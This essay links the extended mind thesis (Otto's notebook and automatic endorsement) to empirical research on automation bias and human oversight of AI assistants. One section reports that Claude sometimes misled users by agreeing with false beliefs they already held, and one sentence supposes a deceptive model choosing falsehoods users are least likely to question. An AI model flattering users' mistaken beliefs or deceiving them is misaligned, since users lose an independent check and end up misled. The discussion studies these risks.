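# Extended mind conditions and the risk of accepting AI outputs automatically

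## The four conditions for a notebook to be part of a mind

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can literally be part of a person's mental states or thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) gave its best-known defence in *The extended mind*, using the example of a man with a failing memory and the notebook he carries everywhere. They argue that the notebook resembles a memory partly because the man believes what he reads in it without checking it, an attitude called automatic endorsement. Researchers who study human oversight of automated systems treat the same attitude as a dangerous error. This disagreement now has practical importance because of the spread of assistants, products that use large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own) to answer questions or carry out tasks. A person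 may consult an assistant as often as the man consults his notebook, and assistants are sometimes wrong.

### From a Tetris button to a notebook

Clark and Chalmers discuss thinking before belief. They imagine a person at a screen who has to judge whether a shape will fit a slot, as players of the video game Tetris do. She can turn the shape in her imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. In a third, science-fiction version, a brain implant turns it as fast as the computer would. Clark and Chalmers take the implant to be clearly on a par with imagination. The button does the same computational work as the implant, so they see no good reason to treat it differently. Real players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, not just to steer a shape whose fit they already know. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whom Clark and Chalmers cite,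 estimate that a quarter turn on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while the same turn in the head takes roughly 1,000.

The rule of thumb behind this is called the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job in a task, and nobody would hesitate to call that job part of thinking if it happened inside the head, then the outside thing is part of the thinking. The principle means only that location alone is no reason to treat two processes differently. It does not imply that buttons or notebooks work like brain tissue.

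Clark and Chalmers think a resource outside the head must be reliably connected to its owner to count as part of the mind. The connection is reliable enough if the resource is generally there when its owner needs it, as a slide rule is for an engineer who always wears it on his belt. They see some merit in the objection that a game console, unlike a brain, doesn't go everywhere with its owner, but they don't require the connection to be constant. Brains also have lapses, in sleep, drink and strong emotion, and nobody concludes from these that memory is not part of the mind.

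### Inga, Otto and Twin Otto

Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed this about the museum even before she recalled it. A belief that a person holds while not thinking about it is called a standing belief, and most of a person's beliefs are of this kind.

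Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns, and looks things up when he needs them. When he hears about the exhibition, he opens the notebook, finds the museum's address, and walks there. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. The entry, though outside his body, guides his actions the way a memory guides hers.

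One objection is that before Otto opened the notebook, he believed only that the address was in it, and he formed the belief about 53rd Street when he read the entry. Clark and Chalmers reply that this description takes "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she wanted to see the exhibition, believed that her memory held the address, and then retrieved 53rd Street from it. She just remembers the address, without needing a belief about her memory. The notebook is just as constant for Otto, so mentioning it in explanations of almost everything he does would add nothing to them. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark named the objection the "Otto 2-step" and reported that it was still the most common response to the argument.

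The reply works better for some questions than for others. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), Chalmers noted that one can also ask why Otto reached for his notebook. The natural answer is that he did not know where the museum was and believed that the notebook contained the address, which includes the extra step. Chalmers concluded that the right description depends on what one wants to explain. The notebook is a background constant when explaining Otto's route through the city, but not when explaining the movement of his hand. The claim that Otto has a standing belief is therefore strongest where looking things up has become so routine that it needs no explanation.

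Clark and Chalmers then add Twin Otto, who is just like Otto except that some time ago he mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. The two men are now physically identical from the skin inwards, yet Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and Twin Otto believes that it is on 51st. Earlier philosophers, notably Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, had already used imaginary twins to argue that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on the person's surroundings. Their twins behave exactly alike, but Otto and Twin Otto walk to different streets because their notebooks currently contain different addresses.

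Clark and Chalmers consider many other differences between Otto and Inga. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto cannot read in the dark, but Inga keeps her beliefs even when she is asleep and cannot use them. Otto's access is slow, but so is that of Lucy, a hypothetical friend of Inga's whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and Lucy clearly has beliefs. They had most trouble with the fact that Otto has to see the entry and read it. They answered that if Otto and the notebook are treated as a single system, reading is more like information moving within a brain than like perception. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers later called this "something of a stretch". He now considers the idea that the mind stops at perception and action by far the strongest objection to the thesis, though not a decisive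 one.

### The four conditions and their hedges

If Otto's notebook is in, a great many other things might be. Clark and Chalmers raise a run of puzzle cases, among them whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and decline to give categorical answers to all of them. What they offer is a list of four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

1. Constant use. Where the information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
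2. Easy access. The information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement. In their words, "upon retrieving information from the notebook he automatically endorses it".
4. Past endorsement. Otto consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Philosophers usually call these features conditions, but the word is a little too strong. Clark and Chalmers say that the notion of belief applies less and less as cases lose the features. Someone who rarely acts without consulting her Filofax, a paper organiser, is much like Otto, while someone who often answers "I don't know" without opening it is less like him. In cases between these, whether the person has the belief may have no definite answer, or the answer may depend on the standards in play when somebody asks. Past endorsement has the weakest standing of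 the four. Clark and Chalmers call its status as a criterion "arguable", since people can perhaps acquire beliefs they never consciously endorsed, through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They say the other three, constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement, "certainly play a crucial role".

Twin Otto gives another reason to doubt the past-endorsement condition, though Clark and Chalmers do not make this argument. He endorsed 51st Street when he wrote it down if he had misheard the address, but not if his pen slipped. They credit him with the belief without asking which mistake he made.

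Some critics have read the list as a definition. In the blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Aizawa takes the features to be necessary and sufficient, and offers Dotto as a counterexample. Dotto's memory for names is always correct, but he distrusts it and never relies on it. By the condition of automatic endorsement, he would seem to have no memories of names, which is absurd. Chalmers replied in the comments that he and Clark had meant nothing so strict, only that a state lacking too many of the features is probably not a belief. Daniel Weiskopf, another philosopher in the thread, suggested that Dotto remembers the names but does not believe them. That seems right. A notebook can store an address whatever its owner thinks of it, and his endorsement matters only to whether he believes the address.

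In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet was likely to fail several of these conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Certain files on a person's own computer might qualify. They were more willing to count other people. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs could play the same role for the other as the notebook does for Otto, and they considered "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility" central to such cases. The waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. Both discussions mention trust, but neither mentions past endorsement, which would fit a couple poorly because each partner knows a good deal that the other has never considered.

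### What automatic endorsement does in the argument

Suppose instead that Otto checks every entry before he relies on it. He finds 53rd Street in the notebook, then rings the museum before he sets off. He still uses the notebook constantly and still has easy access to it, but now nobody can explain his walk without mentioning it. He wanted to see the exhibition, found an entry that gave 53rd Street, confirmed it with the museum, and concluded that the museum was there. The explanation now needs the step about the notebook, which was one step too many in the original case. This cautious Otto treats the entry as evidence. The notebook gave him a good place to start looking, but he had no belief about the street before he opened it.

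A remark by Chalmers in the comments on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* fits this reading. He wrote that by "endorse" he and Clark meant more or less "occurrently believe", that is, believe consciously at that moment. Otto reads the entry and thereby believes it, with no further step. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's remembering the same way, though other philosophers dispute that ordinary memory is so uncritical. Endorsement is not enough by itself. A tourist who opens a guidebook once may immediately believe what he reads, but Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to say he has a standing belief in its contents.

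In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark restated the list as three rough-and-ready criteria. The resource must be reliably available and typically invoked, its user must endorse the information more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to access when needed. Clark dropped the past endorsement condition and explained what automatic endorsement means. The user should not usually scrutinize the information the way people scrutinize one another's opinions, and should deem it about as trustworthy as a clear memory. "More or less" and "usually" allow for an occasional check. Otto's notebook meets the criteria, as would a brain implant, but a book on a shelf at home does not. Clark also rejects Google on a phone because it lacks automatic endorsement.

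In the 2008 book, Clark put past endorsement back on the list, still with misgivings. He thought many readers would otherwise find that the thesis gave people far too many standing beliefs. Some critics say the thesis implies that everyone with a search engine believes everything on Google. Chalmers replies that requiring people to endorse information when they retrieve it reduces the number of beliefs, that requiring past endorsement can reduce it further, and that he would accept whatever surprising beliefs remain.

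Clark also described when the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind. The philosopher Kim Sterelny had objected that notebooks, unlike memories, exist in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so their users have to stay on guard. Clark agreed that being on guard would exclude the notebook from Otto's mind, but he denied that Otto is on guard. Otto, he wrote, "must not feel compelled to check and double-check retrieved information". If Otto noticed somebody meddling with the entries and became careful with them, the notebook would from then on no longer be part of his mind. Clark allowed that Otto might also become suspicious by mistake, when nobody had touched the notebook. The notebook's status therefore depends on how Otto treats the entries, whether or not they are true. None of the four conditions requires accuracy, which is appropriate for an account of belief,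 since people often have false beliefs.

The best-known objection to the thesis is that being causally coupled to a mind does not make something part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that Clark would have to say a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They point out that nerve cells drive muscles without being part of them. Clark replied that neither a pencil nor a single neuron thinks, and that what matters is whether the coupling puts information in a position to guide reasoning and action as a belief would. This answers the charge of fallacy but leaves open which couplings have that effect. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher (Zed Adams, not the Fred Adams who writes with Aizawa) defend the original argument for the thesis against that charge, but observe that a bungee jumper is tightly coupled to the cord without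 thinking with it. They propose that the whole system must take responsibility for what it represents, through a kind of self-criticism. This proposal is in tension with the condition that Otto meets by accepting what is in his notebook without checking it.

### The wrong street

In research on oversight, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. This tendency can persist even when other information contradicts the output, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links it to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

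Otto can meet that standard only by luck or by having kept good notes. Because he accepts every entry, he relies appropriately on his notebook only while it is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas the output of a language model is just the sort of thing that nobody should endorse automatically.

Automatic acceptance can mislead someone even without a computer. Twin Otto hears about the exhibition, reads 51st Street in his notebook and goes there, although the museum is on 53rd Street. If he habitually rang the museum first, he would discover the mistake, but the entry would then be evidence he had looked up and rejected, and he would never have held the false belief. His automatic endorsement of the entry is why the wrong address counts as his belief and why he ends up on the wrong street.

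## Why oversight research treats automatic acceptance as a fault

Calling the museum helps Twin Otto only because the person who answers can contradict his notebook. Likewise, if a benefits officer approves every decision a program proposes, the final decisions contain exactly the mistakes the program made. A human check can add safety only if the person can disagree with the machine, and it makes decisions safer overall only if the person disagrees mostly when the machine is wrong.

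Oversight researchers study how often a person and a machine working together make mistakes. A person who endorses the machine's outputs automatically won't catch its errors, so automatic endorsement is almost by definition a fault by that measure. Clark and Chalmers are asking what Otto believes, so they don't require his notebook to be accurate.

### Errors in a simulated cockpit

This research developed around cockpits, power stations and intensive care units, where the computers that monitored equipment were usually right and the people beside them were busy. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They reported that people without the computer outperformed people who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Skitka's report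 to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, and its figures are more mixed.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, which allowed errors of omission. On another six, it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, which allowed errors of commission. Skitka told the students with the aid that it might fail but that their other instruments never would. Afterwards, all of them remembered that the other instruments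 were accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations an average of 3.92 times out of six. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Aviation Today (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, though, the students who had it made about 83 correct responses and the others made about 72. On the twelve events where it failed, the aided students made about six fewer correct responses than the others. Over all 100 events, the aided students made 88.7 correct responses and the others made 83.7. If the gain and loss per event had stayed the same, the aid would have had to fail on about 20 events in 100 before its users were worse off. On these figures, unaided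 students did better only on the events the aid got wrong, but those are still the events that matter if the pilot is there as a safeguard.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, uses attention to explain why people who know that an aid is fallible stop looking at instruments that are not. Researchers had typically studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and the review brings the two into one theory. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A student who is busy steering, for example, takes attention away from the job that the machine already seems to be doing. Errors of omission follow because people who rely on an alarm to prompt them don't look when there is no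 alarm. Errors of commission can arise because the person never looks at the other instruments, or looks but gives them too little weight.

On this account, people can make these errors without overrating the machine. The students in Skitka's study followed their aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in recommending actions, but they put both figures at about 82%.

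### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose that an assistant gets a share *e* of its answers wrong and that its user catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. The share of all answers that are wrong and get past the user is then *e*(1 − *d*). Here is what this gives for two imaginary users:

| Assistant's error rate (*e*) | Share of errors caught (*d*) | Errors in 1,000 answers | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
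| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The second user is far less careful but lets through less than a quarter as many errors. The first user would have to catch 91% of the assistant's mistakes to do as well. So a better assistant with a lazier user can be safer on average than a worse assistant with a careful one. Once an assistant's error rate falls below 4%, even a user who checks nothing lets through fewer errors than the first user.

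When the assistant's error rate is between 4% and 10%, the result depends on how much the user relaxes. At 5%, a user who catches fewer than one error in five is worse off than the careful user of the 10% assistant. This can happen in practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI system evaluated CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose system was deliberately imperfect.

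The formula also shows why people might reasonably check less as assistants improve. Checking an answer takes about the same effort however accurate the assistant is, but it prevents fewer errors when the assistant is rarely wrong. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point prevents one error per 1,000 answers if the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, but only one per 10,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

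Among other things, this sum leaves out the share of right answers that a suspicious user rejects, *r*. Suppose the user of the 1% assistant becomes much more wary, catching 60% of its errors but also rejecting 5% of its right answers. Now only 4 errors in 1,000 answers get through, but the user has rejected about 50 right answers to catch 6 wrong ones. If rejecting an answer only means looking it up, the user loses only some time. If it means replacing the answer with the user's own guess, most of those 50 become new errors. In that case the user improves on the assistant only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*r*, that is, when the errors caught outnumber the right answers rejected. Even this overstates the benefit of checking, because it assumes that everyone who spots an error then finds the right answer.

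The sum also counts every error equally, although nine errors that include a wrong drug dose may kill someone, while forty wrong museum addresses only waste people's time. To compare the two users properly, one would need error and catch rates for each kind of mistake, and would have to weight each kind by the harm it does. An assistant could improve its average by eliminating trivial mistakes while serious ones remained as common as before.

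The sum is also the same no matter who makes which errors. If nine errors in 1,000 answers come from a few people who are each wrong about something different, their colleagues can often correct them. But millions of people use the same model, and it may give them all the same wrong answer to a question. In that case, a colleague who might have corrected the mistake has probably made it too.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for deliberate errors. A person who can influence an assistant's answers and wants to mislead its users will pick the falsehoods that users are least likely to question. So would a model that had learned to deceive. The rate at which users catch accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to how many of these falsehoods they would catch.

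### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

A cockpit alarm signals a problem, whereas an AI assistant usually gives a finished answer with an explanation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when that answer is wrong. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, which is close to what Otto does with his notebook. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result.

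Their three experiments used seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the answer that comes to mind is ten. Participants with an assistant could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

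In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those who had it consulted it on just over half the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The third experiment had 450 participants. Some of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had got each puzzle right. All participants in this experiment did one puzzle without the assistant, for comparison. The table gives the share of puzzles that people got right, including those on which they had the assistant but did not consult it:

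| Group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 46% to 32%, and this fall is a better measure of the harm than the figure of 79.8%, which exaggerates it. The assistant's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many of those who appeared to follow the advice would probably have given the same answer anyway.

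The assistant also helped on average, although it was wrong about half the time. Across both kinds of puzzle in the first experiment, people with the assistant got about 51% right, compared with 46% for people without it. On the same figures, it would have had to be wrong on nearly two thirds of the puzzles to make people worse off. The students in the flight simulation also gained overall from an aid that misled them on particular events. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong.

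Payment and feedback made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, against 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they had not simply become more distrustful. They still accepted most of the wrong answers. When the assistant was wrong, they got 45.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 64.2% without it. On average, the assistant did not help this group. Because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, their experiment cannot show which of the two caused the improvement.

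The second experiment, with 485 participants, tested the effect of a 30-second limit on each puzzle. When the assistant was wrong, people who consulted it at least twice got 20.4% of the puzzles right with unlimited time and 12.1% with the limit. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did better on a two-minute reasoning test, were less likely to accept them.

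Shaw and Nave also pooled the trials on which people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. People adopted its answer on 73.2% of these trials. They rejected it and found the right answer on 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%, so about a quarter of the rejections led to a different wrong answer.

Puzzles of this kind are a narrow test, and each participant used the assistant in just one session. The planted errors were also far more frequent than the errors a current assistant would make on such puzzles. The experiments are better evidence that people will accept a wrong answer they could have caught than of how often they do so in ordinary use.

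### Assistants at work and in private life

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically about 59% of them, for instance by checking the output against another source. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the AI could do each task, that they could do it themselves, and that they could evaluate the output.

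People who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report thinking critically. The odds were roughly half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output. General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for confidence in the particular task.

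Many respondents explained why they had not thought critically. In 83 of the 319 responses, they cited trust in the AI or reliance on it. In another 58, they said the output was difficult to inspect, often because they did not know the subject. They thought the task too trivial to matter in 55 responses and cited lack of time in 44. One salesperson had a daily quota and risked losing the job by missing it. A marketing writer left verification to colleagues. Someone who had asked for a more professional version of a passage wrote, "I knew ChatGPT could do it without difficulty".

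That last respondent may well have been right. The survey did not measure whether the outputs were correct, so it cannot show whether people checked too little or saved their effort for tasks that needed it. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because confidence may make people check less, but finding mistakes may also make them less confident. All the figures depend on people's own reports of how they had been thinking.

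In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million actual conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude on its consumer site during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

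Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The classifiers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted.

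In the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, users seldom tested what Claude told them. Most sought confirmation and then built on it. When Claude misled them, it was rarely by inventing facts and usually by agreeing with something they already believed, such as that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. The mistake therefore usually started with the user, whereas in the flight simulation it started with the machine. If Claude agrees with whatever a user thinks, its agreement that a suspicion is reasonable gives the user no independent second opinion. For checking to work, the person and the machine must each be able to disagree with the other.

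In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated positively more often than average, as were those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because they often recognised the mistake.

These figures are rough because the classifiers made mistakes and saw each conversation in isolation, and a conversation that could mislead someone may not have done so. But Sharma and colleagues think their count of actual harm is probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never go back and say so. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates applied, about 76,000 of them would have a severe potential to distort beliefs, and an average error rate would hide these rare but serious failures.

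### When the human makes things worse

People can also go wrong by trusting a machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, a person and a system together did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and 0.54 worse than the system alone when the system was better.

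Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's leading language models, many used simple systems that sorted cases into categories, and the results varied greatly between experiments. The effect sizes may therefore not carry over to current assistants.

Checking a reliable assistant's answers can leave people with more errors than accepting them all. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the assistant rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If they rejected answers at the same rates when using an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers they would reject about 20 of the 100 wrong ones and about 66 of the 900 right ones. Even if they corrected every error they caught, they would end up with 46 more wrong answers than if they had accepted everything. At these rates, people improve on the assistant only if it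 is wrong more than about 27% of the time. They would presumably reject fewer answers as they learned that it was reliable, but even a small share of mistaken rejections can cancel the benefit of checking a good system.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%, so doctors who accepted its answers automatically would have done better. In another study the paper cites, AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's own statement that automatic endorsement is the main way human-AI teams fail.

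### Telling justified reliance from missed warnings

The obvious objection to calling automatic acceptance a fault is that following a system that is usually right is sensible. Someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally be wrong, but those errors are not evidence of bad reasoning. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal where the system is statistically better than the person.

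People who follow wrong advice are at fault only if there was a warning sign they could have noticed without unreasonable effort, and they had reason to believe it over the advice. The complaint against automatic acceptance is easier to defend with these limits, since people need not check everything but should respond to signs of error they can readily see.

Skitka's flight simulation comes closest to meeting this test. When the aid was wrong, a gauge or the map on the same screen showed the correct information, and the students knew that these instruments were always right and the aid was not. Students with the aid steered no better than those without it, and reported that the experiment took just as much effort. Nothing Skitka measured therefore supports the defence that they had a lot to do and sensibly saved their attention for steering.

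In Shaw and Nave's study, participants could spot a wrong answer only by checking it against the puzzle, which many could not have solved unaided. For them, trusting the assistant may have been the best option. But payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected by 22 percentage points without making them reject more right ones, so many people in the comparison group must have accepted wrong answers they could have caught. The feedback also showed people that the assistant was often wrong. The comparison group lacked this reason to look closely, so its trust is easier to excuse.

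In a 2023 experiment on mammograms, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites, radiologists' accuracy fell from its usual level of around 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they took to be an AI system suggested the wrong category for an image. The accuracy of more experienced radiologists also fell, but by less. The images contained the evidence against the suggestions, and these radiologists could usually read such images correctly.

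The survey by Lee and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. The averages in the meta-analysis cannot separate them either, because they show how well people and systems performed together but not what anyone overlooked. The conversations with Claude offer only hints. Some users who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition, so they probably had some warning and ignored it. Most of those who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, and a transcript seldom shows whether they had any good reason for doubt when Claude agreed with them.

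## Clark's defence of unreflective trust

Otto's belief that the museum is on 53rd Street is true, but a true belief can be a lucky guess rather than knowledge. Clark and Chalmers argued only that Otto believes the address. To know it, he would seem to need some grounds for trusting his notebook, or at least some way of noticing when an entry is wrong. Because he accepts every entry automatically, he appears to have neither. In *What "Extended Me" Knows* (2015), Clark argues that Otto's brain may keep track of the notebook's reliability without his being aware of it. If so, automatic endorsement can come with some protection against error.

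### The thermometer and the hidden helper

According to a simple theory called reliabilism, a person knows something if the belief is true and comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whose 2010 paper Clark takes as his starting point, thinks this theory counts too much as knowledge. His example is Temp, who finds out how warm a room is by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper keeps changing the room's temperature to match the reading, so Temp's beliefs are always true. Pritchard concludes that Temp doesn't know the temperature, because his success has nothing to do with any ability of his own. Palermos (2011), in *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended*, describes the problem as the facts responding to Temp's beliefs rather than the other way round.

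Clark agrees, partly because calling someone knowledgeable tells other people when they can rely on that person. Temp would start making mistakes as soon as the helper fell ill, and people who had seen him be right every day would not expect them.

Pritchard's remedy is to require that knowledge come from the knower's own ability. He considers two versions of this requirement. Both say that the true belief must come from a reliable process that is properly integrated into the person's "cognitive character", which is roughly the settled set of abilities and habits by which someone forms beliefs. They differ in how much credit the person must deserve:

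- **Weak condition:** a person knows something only if the success is to a significant degree creditable to the person's own thinking.
- **Strong condition:** a person knows something if and only if the success is primarily creditable to the person's own thinking.

Pritchard chooses the weak condition because the strong one rules out too much. In one example, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town, asks the first person she meets for directions, and gets correct ones. Most of the credit belongs to her informant, but Pritchard thinks she now knows the way. Although she trusts her informant quickly, he assumes that the town isn't notorious for dishonest informants and that she wouldn't have asked an obvious tourist or believed something obviously false.

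Clark imagines that the helper takes every Wednesday off. Temp notices that the projects he and his friends base on his temperature beliefs tend to fail on Wednesdays, so he stops trusting the thermometer on that day. He now seems to meet the weak condition. Pritchard describes how Temp could meet even the strong condition. If Temp found out about the whole arrangement, including the helper, he could take responsibility for relying on the thermometer.

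### Pritchard's careful Otto

Pritchard thinks his weak condition fits the extended mind thesis well, and he uses Otto to show it. In his version, Otto gradually notices his memory fading and starts carrying a notebook. Pritchard sees intellectual virtue in this decision and in the trouble Otto takes to keep the notebook at hand, since someone who cared less about the truth would have let the memories go. Pritchard finds it hard to see how beliefs from the notebook could be knowledge if Otto had no idea that it was reliable, or why.

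Clark replies that he and Chalmers left this awareness out on purpose. People normally remember things without treating their memory as an object and judging its reliability, much as they use their hands without attending to them until something goes wrong. The more Otto thinks about the notebook's reliability, the less it works like a memory and the more it seems like equipment that needs careful handling. Clark concedes that a real Otto would probably go through a stage like this, and the notebook can become part of his mind only after he leaves that stage. Clark assumes that the parts of a mind mostly go unexamined, which the philosopher Gloria Andrada disputes.

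### The extended knowledge dilemma

Clark calls the practices and processes that keep unreliable information from becoming belief "epistemic hygiene". His extended knowledge dilemma is that Otto either consciously treats the notebook as something that needs such hygiene or doesn't:

- If he does, the notebook looks, at that moment, more like external equipment. It may give him knowledge, but it isn't part of him.
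- If he doesn't, the notebook seems unable to give him knowledge, even by Pritchard's weak condition.

Otto can therefore have knowledge or an extended mind, but not both. Clark thinks this threatens the extended mind thesis, because it would be odd if notebooks could hold people's beliefs but never their knowledge.

The choice makes a difference to what Otto knows while the notebook is still shut. Wheeler argues in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* that someone whose mind includes an external store knows the stored facts before looking them up. If the store is only a useful aid, she knows only how to find them. An Otto who consciously looks after his notebook is using it as an aid, so he knows where to find the address but learns it only when he reads it. He still gets to 53rd Street, so the dilemma is a bigger problem for the extended mind thesis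 than for Otto's practical use of the notebook.

The words "at that moment" seem to leave room for earlier checks. Otto might test his notebook for a month, satisfy himself that it is reliable, and never think about the matter again. The tests would support his knowledge, and his later habits would still make the notebook part of his mind. But the tests only cover the notebook as it was during that month. That limitation matters a lot for a product that its maker keeps changing, though hardly at all for a paper notebook.

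Otto may also be unable to carry out the tests. According to a 2018 book review in NDPR, an online journal of philosophy reviews, J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup propose that a resource can extend someone's thinking only if the person has a reliable, non-circular way to endorse its reliability. Otto can't use the notebook to confirm its own reliability, and his memory is too poor for him to rely on instead. The review adds that most theories of knowledge have trouble with circularity, so this problem may not count against notebooks in particular.

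### Asking less of the knower

Pritchard requires reflection only in some cases. A child can learn about her surroundings by looking at them without knowing why eyesight is reliable, and he would say the same of someone who had a reliable device fitted at birth. He thinks a device fitted later is different because the person should reflect on whether to trust it. Clark, however, believes that a sufficiently well-designed device could provide knowledge as soon as it is fitted. He cites Fred Adams's example of cataract patients, who can see accurately through their new lenses without knowing what makes the lenses reliable.

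Pritchard also concedes that new devices can count as weakly integrated if the user "would respond to discrepancies were they to occur". In a later chapter, which NDPR summarises, he allows that a child could gain knowledge through night-vision glasses without reflecting on them at all.

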